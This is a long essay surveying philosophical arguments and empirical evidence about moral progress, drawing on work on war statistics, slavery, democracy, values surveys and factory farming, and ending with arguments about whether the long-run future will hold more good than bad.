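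Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains moral progress without appealing to moral truth. He argues that early hunter-gatherers overthrew the dominant males who had tyrannised them and formed fairly egalitarian groups. Agriculture brought hierarchy back, because militaristic societies wiped out or absorbed their neighbours. But most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused, so they push back whenever they can. As societies become richer and safer, people also empathise with one another more easily, which makes them more liberal still. In Cofnas's view, neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so moral convergence by itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that realists need further evidence that people converged for the right reasons.

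*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether values have converged at all, since people's opinions may vary as much as they did thousands of years ago. The post argues that growing wealth, which alters values in predictable ways, explains the change in values much better than slow learning of moral truth does. If so, the change would be drift, even though it had a direction. But wealth also pays for schools and books, so a change that wealth causes could still involve learning.

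Cofnas seems right that convergence alone proves little, but self-interest may still have something to do with moral truth. If slavery is wrong mainly because of what it does to slaves, a process that gives slaves more power to resist will tend to end slavery and other wrongs of the same kind. A realist could therefore accept much of Cofnas's history. But to call this process reliable, she has to assume that the slaves' interests matter as much as their owners', which is one of the liberal beliefs she was trying to support.

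Huemer's account has a similar gap. He needs a way to tell that the reformers were less biased than their opponents without assuming that the reformers were right. He argues that liberal beliefs tend to go against the biases we would expect from evolution and culture, such as favouring one's own group. That is some evidence, but a belief can oppose a bias and still be false. According to Sauer and colleagues, he also denies that a similar explanation applies to the trend towards more redistribution and government regulation. He may have good reasons for treating that trend differently, but then those reasons matter more than the trend's existence. Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* that realism cannot account for moral progress.

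### Progress without a destination

Philip Kitcher thinks we can recognise moral progress without knowing any moral truth that it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he replaces "progress to" with "progress from". A person who leaves a burning house is better off even if she has nowhere to go. On Kitcher's view, morality began as a remedy for "altruism failures", in which members of a small group ignored one another's interests and put the whole group at risk. Rules requiring people to give weight to others' wishes made cooperation easier. He thinks moral progress means finding better solutions to such problems, and that new ones will always arise.

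This reduces the danger of self-congratulation, because the people who had the problem can help judge whether it has gone away. Slaves resented slavery long before most free people turned against it. But planters resented abolition, so we can't tell from resentment alone which changes are solutions. Kitcher counts a solution as justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation where everyone was fully informed and sympathised with the others. A planter who really sympathised with his slaves would find it hard to defend owning them.

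Kitcher's procedure assumes a good deal of liberal morality, though less than a full list of liberal conclusions would. Someone who believes in natural hierarchy, for example, will ask why slaves should have a place in the conversation. The procedure also has trouble with *Brave New World*, where hardly anyone resents anything and the rulers could even say they had solved the problem of social instability. Kitcher could reply that the inhabitants would object if they were fully informed, but people who have no desire for love or knowledge might learn all about both and still not object.

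Sauer and colleagues attribute to Catherine Wilson another way to avoid relying on moral facts, which is to compare moralities as we might compare scientific theories. One morality can be better than another because it has theoretical advantages, whether or not it describes any external truth. Consistency is an obvious candidate, but a country that declares all people equal and keeps slaves can become consistent either by freeing the slaves or by withdrawing the declaration.

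Anti-realists can also accept the first step of the self-congratulation argument and judge by their present values. Calling abolition progress then means that it brought the world closer to what we now care about. This is coherent, but if the Nazis had won the war, their grandchildren could have made the same kind of claim with equal justification. An anti-realist who judges by idealised values, the ones we would hold after more information and thought, can at least say that a whole society is mistaken by its own idealised values. However, different people might end up with different values after ideal reflection, and then there would be more than one answer to whether a change was progress.

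Jamieson, like Buchanan and Powell, starts from clear examples. He says that any plausible measure must count as progress such things as respect for animals, the reduction of poverty, and the abolition of war and slavery. Several quite different moral theories agree on these examples, which makes the choice of examples less arbitrary. But Jamieson concedes that his confidence in them may reflect the liberal culture he lives in. A culture that admired warriors would not count the abolition of war as progress.

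Relativists think these attempts are bound to fail. Jesse Prinz holds that moral claims are true only relative to a culture's values, so no set of values can be morally better than another. In his view, what we call moral progress is only "moral conversion", and it feels like progress because any set of values looks best when judged by its own standards. He does allow "extramoral" improvements, such as gains in consistency, stability and well-being, and abolition might be one of these.

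A relativist can therefore share much of Parfit's hope. She can hope that our successors will prevent most suffering, and regard this as an extramoral gain. But if our descendants came to enjoy cruelty, she would have to call that a moral conversion too. She could still hate the prospect and try to prevent it, but she could call their morality worse than ours only by our own standards. Most people who fear such descendants mean more than that. This doesn't refute relativism, but it makes it harder to accept.

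### Tests of process

People who disagree about where morality should end up might still agree on which ways of changing it are good or bad. They could ask whether a change came from correcting factual errors, whether the people affected were heard, whether anyone used force, and whether people who know both moralities prefer the later one. These tests are useful, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

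Correcting factual errors often improves moral views, because people have used false beliefs to justify terrible things. Williams imagines two anti-Semites who support genocide. One makes the factual error of thinking that Jews are conspiring to overthrow civilisation, and the other makes the moral error of thinking that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. If a country persecuted Jews because of the first error, learned that there was no conspiracy, and carried on because of the second, it would have corrected a factual error without making moral progress.

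Giving people a hearing would have exposed many wrongs sooner. Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people have a "moral blindness" that arguments alone rarely cure, so those they have wronged may need to organise and cause disruption. However, Cofnas notes that animals can't protest on their own behalf. A society could consult every human being and build more factory farms with their unanimous support. Someone could speak for the animals, but she would first have to decide what we owe them, which is the sort of question the test was meant to help answer.

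The absence of force seems a good sign, since people who change their minds under threat haven't learned anything. But slavery in the American South ended through a civil war. Huemer recounts that Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation to help the Union win, and that it took effect as the Confederacy lost. By this test, slavery ended in the wrong way. A defender of the test could reply that slavery involved more coercion than the war did. That is plausible over the long run, but the test would then depend on the result of the change and not only on how it came about.

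A preference between two moralities is worth more if it comes from experience of both. Williams makes a related point about Prohibition, which Congress put into the American constitution instead of leaving it to ordinary law. Later legislators had seen its effects and knew more about it than the people who voted for it, but they needed a supermajority to undo it. Still, experience doesn't make people impartial. A planter who lived through the Civil War knew life with and without slavery, and might well have preferred to own people. Experience can also change the person who is judging. If Huxley's rulers conditioned an adult from our world to love theirs, she would remember both and prefer theirs. And if Nagel is right that some values make sense only to people with certain institutions, it may be impossible to know two very different moralities equally well.

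The tests work better together because a morality can pass one and fail another. The conditioned visitor prefers the new morality, but her rulers forced it on her. The country with the factory farms used no force, but it may have had to overlook what science shows about animal pain. If our descendants' values passed all four tests, their disagreement with us would be a serious but not conclusive reason to think again, since people can reason freely and openly and still be wrong. The tests also aren't neutral, because an aristocrat or a religious authority might see no reason to give everyone a hearing. They still allow for descendants who share our standards for changing one's mind but reach conclusions that would surprise us.

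### Progress and power

Critical theorists, who study how ideas help to sustain domination, object to talk of progress on more political grounds. Theodor Adorno complained that Hegel's philosophy of history reconciles people to past suffering and justifies the present order. If every war advanced freedom, as this philosophy suggests, nobody has to answer for the people killed. Adorno and Max Horkheimer described the rise of modern science, technology and capitalism as regression.

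Postcolonial critics add that European thinkers ranked other societies as backward, which gave empires an excuse to conquer and "civilise" them. Aníbal Quijano notes that Europe owed much of its rise to the unpaid labour of people in the Americas, and to their silver, crops and skill in mining and farming. Accounts that explain Europe's modernity by its own learning alone leave those people out.

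This history is a good reason to distrust conquerors' stories of their own progress, but it doesn't show that nothing has improved. The critics themselves think that colonialism was wrong, which implies that the world became better in one respect when it ended. Defenders such as Buchanan and Powell argue that without any measure of progress we couldn't call the abolition of slavery an improvement or work out how to escape present injustice. Unlike Hegel, they don't claim that history must bring improvement. Amy Allen accepts part of this reply. She wants to keep improvement as a goal, but thinks it should begin with "unlearning", in which people question their own moral certainties.

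Michele Moody-Adams, whom Sauer and colleagues quote, thinks we must believe progress is possible if we are to see any moral point in acting. Catherine Lu disagrees. She thinks tragic stories can do more than stories of progress for people who live with the results of colonialism, because they remind the powerful that anyone can fall and the powerless that no oppressor is indestructible. She may be right about which stories are more useful, but their usefulness is not evidence of whether life has got better.

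The critics' suspicion also applies to the future. People with the power to design posthumans might call the result progress because it suited them, as imperial rulers did. Unlike those rulers, they could also design the posthumans to agree that it was progress.

### Probable mistakes

Williams thinks we should distrust our own standards too, because our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible, as with slavery. He gives two arguments.

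One argument is an induction from history. Almost every other society has done terrible things, such as oppressing people for their race or sex, fighting needless wars or torturing prisoners, and many of the people involved thought they were good. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If present values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and living at just that moment would be a remarkable coincidence. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

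Williams doesn't need to assume that our values are right to make this induction. Past societies disagreed with one another, and with us, about slavery, war, punishment and religion, so most societies must have been badly wrong about something, whoever was right. This answers the objection that the induction undermines itself because it relies on our values to judge the past and then gives us reason to doubt them.

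Williams's other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95 percent confident about each of fifteen independent questions, such as whether our prisons or our neglect of the world's poor are catastrophically wrong. The probability that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. Some possible mistakes are opposites, such as punishing criminals far too harshly or far too leniently, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. To show how easily a catastrophe could arise, he supposes that pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans and that killing is wrong in proportion to consciousness. Killing the hundred million pigs that Americans slaughter each year would then be as wrong as killing a million people.

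The 46 percent figure depends heavily on assuming that the fifteen mistakes are independent. If they were mutually exclusive, our chance of avoiding all of them would be only 25 percent. If we were bound to make either all of them or none, it would be 95 percent. Moral mistakes probably cluster to some extent, since someone who is wrong about which beings matter may be wrong about abortion, farming and future generations at once. But if the list were much longer than fifteen, and some mistakes had a probability well above 5 percent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would still be high.

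Williams writes for realists and thinks that denying moral truth is one of the few ways to avoid his conclusion. But an anti-realist who judges by idealised values can't avoid it just by denying moral truth. If she replaces "mistaken" with "what we would reject after more information and thought", the argument works much as before.

If Williams is right, we shouldn't assume that descendants whose values appal us have gone wrong. They may have stopped doing something that we can't yet recognise as terrible. But his argument gives us no general reason to prefer their standards, because they could be wrong in just as many ways. Someone who suspects that her watch is inaccurate doesn't trust a stranger's watch just because it shows a different time; she needs to know how he set it. Similarly, we would need to know how our descendants came by their values before trusting them.

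Williams recommends making it easier to find and correct mistakes. He wants faster intellectual progress, especially in ethics, and a society rich and flexible enough to act on what it learns. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to keep the slave states in the Union. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could not have abolished slavery, and the amendment was written so that nobody could reverse it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have rejected it, since they might have been wrong. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

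Williams is willing to consider large sacrifices for faster progress, including less privacy and less medical care for the dying, and he admits that later generations might have to undo these measures too. A flexible society can also change for the worse more easily. Few people would want the ban on slavery to expire every twenty years unless voters renewed it. Flexibility is an advantage only if later changes tend to be corrections, so it matters how people make them. A society that followed Williams's advice would have reason to let its descendants overturn its values through open argument, while making it as hard as possible for anyone to change them by force or conditioning.

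## Whether there has been moral progress, and whether the trend will last

People who argue that we treat one another better than we used to usually start with killing, because almost every morality condemns most of it and it leaves records. Steven Pinker argued this at length in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He estimated that European homicide rates had fallen tenfold to fiftyfold since the late Middle Ages, depending on the country, and argued that war had declined too.

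The evidence on homicide is much stronger than the evidence on war. Most murders have a single victim and there are many of them every year, so an average over a few decades shows fairly well how violent a society is. Most war deaths come from a few enormous wars, so an average over the same period depends heavily on whether one happened to break out.

### War

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) use this difference to argue against Pinker. They collected 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average. If such wars broke out at random at that average rate, there would be about a 52 percent chance of going any given sixty years without one, so the "long peace" that Pinker and others see since 1945 could be due to chance. The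 historical average may also make war look less deadly than it is, because the very worst wars are so rare that the records may not contain one. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average toll of large conflicts is about twice the recorded average.

Cirillo and Taleb also object to Pinker's practice of counting war deaths as a share of world population. By their middle estimates, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million of the 240 million people then alive (5.4 percent), and the Second World War killed 73 million of 2.3 billion (3.2 percent). Whether war seems to have declined therefore depends partly on whether one counts total deaths or the share of people killed. It also depends on the quality of very old records. They think the true toll of the rebellion could be ten times smaller, in which case the Second World War was worse by both measures.

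The share of people killed measures the danger war posed to an average person, and the number killed measures how much killing there was, so neither is simply the right measure. But even by Pinker's measure, the share, the long peace isn't very surprising. When Cirillo and Taleb scale past death tolls up to today's population, conflicts with at least five million deaths come 35 years apart on average, and the chance of a sixty-year gap is still about 18 percent.

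In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) reached a similar result for 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if at least 26,625 people died in battle, which put it in the top quarter. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years from 1940 onwards. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept each war's starting year and drew its size at random from the historical sizes. He estimated a 62 percent chance of a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003. If nothing has changed, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years is about 43 percent.

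Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century to become statistically significant. This reflects the limits of the test as well as of the evidence for peace, because a test that requires more than 160 calm years could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset accepts this, and says only that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. Cirillo and Taleb claim in their introduction that their results refute the idea of a more peaceful world, but later they say, more accurately, that the data are not evidence for or against a lasting change.

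Other statisticians do find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) looked for dates when the pattern of deaths shifted, and found them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The shifts around 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the world wars, so they fit a return to normal after forty exceptionally violent years at least as well as they fit a long decline.

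The newest figures on armed conflict are bad. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose records go back to 1946, counted 65 active conflicts in 2025. Eight were between states, twice as many as the year before and the most on record. Deaths rose from 187,000 to 244,600. According to Bianet's *Devletler arası çatışmalar 1946’dan bu yana en yüksek seviyede*, a Turkish report on the same release, only 2022 has been deadlier since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, attributes about 76,500 of the deaths to one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians, more than five times the previous year's figure. Fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, used the same program's data but counted more than 255,000 deaths,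 so even careful counts of a recent year differ by about 4 percent.

These figures are weaker evidence against Pinker's view than they may seem. They amount to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with roughly 500 per 100,000 a year for the Second World War on Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. The two counts use different methods, but that can't explain such a large gap. Anyone who thinks that sixty fairly quiet years prove little should think the same of one terrible year. The rise in wars between states is more worrying, because the long peace was supposed to be a change in how states behave towards each other.

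### Slavery, democracy and values

The legal abolition of slavery is the least disputed improvement, but the practice continues. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, or about one person in 300, and that the number had grown by 2.7 million in five years. Governments impose some of this labour. Abolition did not end what made slavery wrong, but it was still a great gain, since people who escape forced labour today don't usually have to fear that a court will return them to an owner.

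Democracy has spread widely since 1800, but recently it has been losing ground. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in about twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. Yet most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, as *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI may affect the long-term future. That pretence would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago, and it shows that the ideal of democracy, like the rejection of slavery, has spread further than the practice.

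The best evidence about values themselves comes from the World Values Survey, which has run for forty years in almost 100 countries. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the survey's findings on "emancipative" values, which include support for freedom of choice and equal opportunity, tolerance of other people's ways of living, and opposition to racial and sexual discrimination. Support for these values has risen in nearly every country surveyed, but the differences between countries remain huge. Average support is three times as high in Sweden as in Nigeria, and in a separate poll 94 percent of Swedes said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7 percent of Nigerians.

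A survey can show that values have changed, but not that they have improved. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth tries to show that they have improved without assuming that emancipative values are correct, which would invite the charge of self-congratulation. A country's wealth, education and access to information predict its support for these values better than its religion or region does. Smyth argues that we would expect people with these advantages to do better at mathematics and science than people who are poor, uneducated and cut off from one another, and that it would be strange if insecurity and ignorance improved people's judgment only about morality.

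This gives some support to emancipative values, but the strength of that support depends on why security and education change people's minds. They may help people reason about strangers' interests, or they may only make tolerance easier, because people with plenty have less to fear from strangers. If security and education made people better at ethics in general, we would expect rich and educated societies to do well on most moral questions, and their treatment of animals is an obvious test.

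### Counting animals

Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to Forethought, factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. About 200 million chickens die for food every day. The rich countries that lead on emancipative values also pioneered factory farming.

Whether this outweighs the human gains depends on how bad the animals' lives are and on how we add lives together. As a rough illustration, suppose 1.6 billion people lived at level 3 in 1900 and 8 billion live at level 5 today. If each factory-farmed animal lives for about two months, roughly 12 billion are alive at any moment. We leave out wild animals and those on traditional farms, and write the average level of a factory-farmed animal's life as minus w.

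| | 1900 | Today, people only | Today, with farmed animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at any moment | 4.8 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion − 12 billion × w |
| Average at any moment | 3 | 5 | 2 − 0.6w |

On the total view, the world has got worse since 1900 if w is greater than about 2.9. At that value, a moment of a caged hen's life is a little more than half as bad as a moment of a human life is good. On the average view, the world has got worse even if the animals' lives are neutral, because so many neutral lives lower the average. That is an odd reason to think the world has got worse, and it may count against the average view more than against the modern world. But one can reach the same conclusion without an unusual theory, by thinking that animals' suffering matters and that most of these animals' lives are bad.

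Total utilitarians could add other losses to the list. Forethought mentions the growth of prisons, excessive caution about useful technologies such as nuclear power, and smaller families. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, there would now be over a billion Americans, most of them presumably glad to exist. Each example is disputable, as Forethought says, and most people would reject the one about family size. Still, the examples suggest that we notice improvements more readily than declines, because people seldom see it as a loss when their society has stopped caring about something.

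### The belief that morality is declining

Most people wrongly believe that ordinary decency has declined. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 survey questions that asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said it had got worse. The result was almost the same for 354,120 people in 59 other countries. Americans were no more likely to report a decline in 2019 than in 1949. They did recognise a few exceptions. For example, 59 percent said the treatment of African Americans had improved.

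If morality had been declining all that time, people should have described their contemporaries less and less favorably. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore collected 107 other questions that pollsters had put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. The questions were only about the present, such as whether people are mostly helpful, or whether the respondent had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue in the past year. The answers hardly changed, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in them.

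Their explanation combines two biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, so the present looks grim, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, the illusion should weaken for people we know personally and for times we can't remember, and it does. Respondents thought that the individuals they knew had become kinder between 2005 and 2020. They also rated people in the year of their own birth no lower than people twenty or forty years before it, which places the start of the perceived decline around their own birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these results make their explanation plausible but don't show that it is the actual cause.

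The study is good evidence against a steep decline in everyday behaviour, but much weaker evidence about moral progress. Flat answers suggest neither improvement nor decline. Many of the questions were about people's impressions of others, and if bad news worsens those impressions in every decade, the answers could stay flat while behaviour changed. People may also judge helpfulness by the standards of their own time. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that a question about letting a stranger go first means the same in any decade, which is fair, but people may not report their own kindness accurately. The study also left out topics whose moral relevance had changed a lot over time, which is where we would look for moral progress. A country could have abolished segregation or built thousands of factory farms while its people held doors for each other as often as before.

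For cruelty on a large scale, Mastroianni and Gilbert rely on historical work like Pinker's, so their study doesn't support that work independently.

### Laws of history

If the human record does show an improvement over the last few centuries, whether it will continue depends on what produced it. The boldest answer is that history has a direction of its own. Hegel held that "Spirit", whose essence is freedom, gradually realises itself in political institutions, using even wars and private ambitions to do so. Marx replaced Spirit with the "productive forces", a society's resources and technology. He thought these determine who owns what and, in the long run, the rest of social life, and so predicted that capitalism would give way to communism.

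A law of progress would make forecasting easy, but nobody can test a proposed law against other histories, because humanity has only one. Believers can also dismiss any setback as temporary. The Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote his hopeful history while hiding from arrest during the Terror, thought that short-term declines could be part of long-term improvement. They can, but a theory that fits every possible decline gives us no reason to expect the next one to be short.

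Immanuel Kant also wrote of a "hidden plan of nature", and some scholars count him among the believers in historical laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors a reading on which he thought progress was only possible. On this reading, we should act as if nature had this plan, because hope and responsible action require that assumption. Similarly, a search party has to assume that a missing child may be alive for it to make sense to keep looking, but the assumption isn't evidence that she is.

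Kant also described how progress could come about. In his view, humans have an "unsocial sociability": they crave dominance over others but also need their company, and this conflict pushes them to use reason and live under common laws. He expected republics to avoid war with one another because a government would need the consent of its citizens, who would have to bear the burdens of war. His forecast depends on citizens bearing those burdens, and that condition can fail. If a republic could fight wars that placed almost no burden on its own citizens, then by Kant's argument, they would have much less reason to refuse.

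### What caused the improvements

Modern explanations of past improvement are conditional in the same way. The table shows what each of five explanations implies if it correctly identifies the main cause.

| Main cause | Further improvement depends on | Prospects for beings who cannot protest |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | People continuing to reason well and acting on their conclusions | Good, since others can argue for them |
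| The victory of liberal powers | Who wins future contests for power | Good only if the winners happen to care |
| Industrial economies that reward liberal values | Whether future economies reward them too | Poor, unless treating them well is profitable |
| Pressure to conform | What the most influential societies demand | Good only if those societies take up their cause |
| Victims' own campaigning | Whether victims can organise | Poor |

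Reasoning has the most hopeful implications, but the evidence that it changes people's morals is mixed, and it seems to matter most when something else makes people listen. The philosopher Anthony Appiah argues that people in Britain and China widely believed the slave trade and foot-binding to be wrong long before they ended them, and that a sense of collective shame and honour finally moved them to act. Cristina Bicchieri found that campaigns in Sudan about the medical harm and injustice of female genital cutting failed because families did it to meet one another's expectations about chastity, beauty and parental love. Reasoning with people about those expectations and redefining them worked better. Psychologists have found that people often use arguments to defend what they already believe, but that small groups whose members have to justify themselves to each other do change their minds.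 Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that pointing out inconsistencies between people's feelings and beliefs was crucial to the success of gay rights.

The explanation from liberal victories implies that modern values are an accident. Forethought suggests that these values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. The claim about Germany seems right, at least for a few generations. But the explanation is harder to reconcile with the survey data, in which wealth and education are associated with emancipative values across very different religions and regions.

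Those data better fit the economic explanation, which is that industrial and post-industrial societies may have become liberal because free, educated workers are more productive. If so, the trend should last only as long as workers are economically valuable. Forethought expects advanced AI to make human labour economically worthless, and a ruler who didn't need educated subjects would lose one reason to treat them well.

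Pressure to conform clearly explains some changes. In 1890, after a long federal campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church said he had received a revelation that Mormons should give it up. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of it. British pressure led many countries to abolish the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. This kind of pressure spreads the values of whoever is strongest, so we would need another reason to expect those values to be good.

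Forethought concludes that past progress would not lead to future progress under any of these three explanations. This is fair for new improvements, but existing gains may outlast their causes. Mormons, for example, did not return to polygamy once federal pressure eased. If conformity or liberal victory explains past progress, the future could therefore keep today's gains without adding to them, whereas the economic explanation suggests that those gains might be lost.

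Campaigns by victims played a large part in ending slavery, winning votes for women and securing civil rights. Such campaigns work partly by changing minds and partly by making injustice harder to sustain. This is encouraging for any future group that can march, strike or vote, but not for those that can't, such as chickens. Future people can't complain about the world we leave them until it is too late for us to change it, and people who never exist can't complain about never existing. Forethought adds that it may become possible to design digital minds that willingly serve us and even enjoy it. Their contentment might be harmless or might hide a serious wrong, but they would never protest and so prompt anyone to find out.

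Moral changes usually have several causes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Buchanan and Powell note that Britain at the time of abolition was unusually rich and secure, with a free press that spread the arguments against slavery. Slaves also rebelled. Animals are a more revealing case, because they can't campaign and people seldom profit from treating them well, so any improvement must come mainly from human reasoning and sympathy. These were enough to end the public burning of cats, which deprived spectators only of an entertainment, but they have not been enough to reduce the number of animals in factory farms, where reform would make food more expensive for billions of people. Reasoning and sympathy can evidently protect beings who cannot protest when this requires little sacrifice, but there is much less evidence that they can do so when the sacrifice is large.

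Technology therefore matters in a way that none of the five explanations covers. If meat grown without animals became cheaper than meat from farms, modest concern for animals might be enough to end factory farming. But new technology also made factory farming possible, so a richer future could make other kinds of cruelty profitable.

### Whether concern can keep widening

Some writers think human nature limits moral progress. For most of our evolutionary past, people lived in small groups that competed for scarce resources. Groups whose members helped one another did better, but kindness to outsiders brought little benefit and could be dangerous. Natural selection therefore left humans with strong loyalty to their own group and suspicion of everyone else. If these tendencies can't be changed, moral concern can't reach much further than it does now. Buchanan and Powell call this view "evoconservatism".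 Some of its supporters, such as Francis Fukuyama, conclude that we shouldn't try to extend moral concern indefinitely. On this view, projects such as global justice and animal rights are bound to fail.

Buchanan and Powell reply that some of what the theory rules out has already happened. People abolished slavery, gave up colonies, and built movements for human rights and for animals. They also argue that the theory misdescribes our ancestors, who traded with other groups, married into them and formed alliances. These conditions would have favoured flexible people, who were open to strangers in good times and hostile to them in bad ones. Buchanan and Powell conclude that culture and circumstances determine how far people's moral concern extends, and that it grows when people are prosperous and physically safe.

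This is a convincing answer to the claim that our tribal tendencies are fixed. But it makes progress depend on safety and prosperity, so it also implies that a long period of war or scarcity could undo much of that progress. The examples involving animals are weaker than the rest. Many more people now believe that animals matter, but the evolutionary argument predicts that moral concern will be hardest to extend to beings who can give nothing in return, and the way people treat farmed animals fits that prediction well.

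Even if the limits are real, there may be ways around them. Sauer and colleagues describe "institutional bypassing", in which a society designs institutions that don't need much goodwill. Markets, for example, get people to cooperate with strangers across the world, even though many participants care only about themselves. This works for anyone who has something to sell or can enforce a contract. Animals have nothing to sell and can't enforce contracts, and they are themselves traded as goods. Beings like that would need an institution designed to represent them, for instance through officials who can sue on their behalf, and somebody would first have to care enough to create it.

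Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept that our nature is exclusionary and conclude that we should change it through biomedical moral enhancement. Their proposal has a similar problem. The people who most need to widen their sympathies have the least reason to want to, and a government that made the treatment compulsory would already have to be wise and well-meaning. Moral enhancement is more likely to help people who want to be better, as a nicotine patch can help someone who wants to stop smoking.

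The evolutionary argument would be much weaker for posthumans, because people who could redesign their own motives would no longer have to keep the ones that helped hunter-gatherers survive. They could remove their suspicion of outsiders, but also their sympathy for any creature whose suffering was useful to them.

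## Whether the long-run future will hold more good than bad

Whether the future will be good on the whole is a separate question from whether it will improve, since a future that keeps improving could still contain more bad than good. The sign of the future is whether its expected total value, good minus bad, is positive or negative. People who want to prevent human extinction for the sake of later generations usually assume that the sign is positive. If it is negative, then on the total view the expected value of those generations counts against preventing extinction.

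### Motives and results

The best-known argument for a positive sign comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill argues that people sometimes produce good things just because they are good, but rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities have typically been means to some other end, or side effects of pursuing one, and sadists may partly want to keep power or show their status. Powerful future people might therefore create an extremely good world on purpose, while hardly anyone would aim at an extremely bad one. MacAskill concludes that the best possible futures are much more likely than the worst, which gives some reason to think the sign is positive. He admits that the worst possible world would be more bad than the best possible world would be good, because the worst experiences are so intense.

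Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept the asymmetry of motives but deny that it shows which futures are likely. They first point out that the best and worst futures may not determine whether the expected value of the future is positive. Suppose the best futures have a 1 percent chance and are worth 1,000, the worst have a 0.1 percent chance and are worth −2,000, and all the others are worth −10. The best futures are ten times as likely as the worst, but the expected value is 10 − 2 − 9.89, or about −1.9.

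Their main objection is that harming is much easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people this afternoon, but hardly anyone could save that many. Living things and societies work well only when many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. Humans have built weapons that could kill billions, but nothing that could do as much good. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they will often do great harm to strangers for smaller benefits to their own circle. Finally, people might create a hell by mistake, but they could not create a paradise that way.

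Persson and Savulescu are right that a terrible future doesn't require anyone to want it. Nobody built factory farms to make chickens suffer. But most of their examples involve destruction, which usually leaves nothing behind rather than something bad. If a war killed everyone, the loss would be enormous compared with what might have been, but the years afterwards would have zero value. For the future to hold far more bad than good, a great deal of misery has to last, and miserable beings need food or energy just as happy ones do, so somebody has to keep supplying it. Survivors of a catastrophe might be wretched for centuries, as Persson and Savulescu fear, but there would probably be few of them. A future is more worrying if its misery is a by-product of something people keep wanting, as in factory farming.

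Threats are an exception to the asymmetry of motives. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) includes them in a long list of reasons for and against optimism. Someone might threaten to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival handed over resources. The threat works best if the suffering would be as bad as possible, so even a person who doesn't enjoy cruelty could have a reason to design extreme misery. Anthis notes that a threat may work without being carried out, and that people can deter threats by committing never to give in.

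### Present lives as evidence

If most lives are already good, a long future that merely resembles the present might have a positive total. MacAskill thinks that most people have positive well-being, though he is fairly pessimistic about animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, cite three kinds of evidence about people:

- In surveys, more than half of the people in nearly every country say they are very or rather happy, and many more remember feeling enjoyment or love than pain or depression.
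- In experience sampling, researchers contact people during their ordinary day and ask how they feel at that moment. Americans in one such study scored an average of 65 out of 100.
- Suicide accounts for only 1.7 percent of deaths in the United States. Among people with depression, 2 to 15 percent eventually kill themselves, which is 10 to 25 times the general rate, so suicide does seem to respond to how well life is going.

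The evidence from suicide is the weakest. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge, people whose lives are bad may stay alive for the sake of their families, or because they fear hell or a failed attempt. The interpretation of the sampling study depends on which score counts as neutral. A result of 65 is good if people who feel neither good nor bad give themselves 50, but bad if they give themselves 70. An average can also hide extremes. If 99 people have a well-being of 1 and one person in agony has a well-being of minus 200, nearly everyone will report being content, yet the total is minus 101. Still, these sources are consistent with one another, and together they make it likely that most people's lives are worth living by their own standards.

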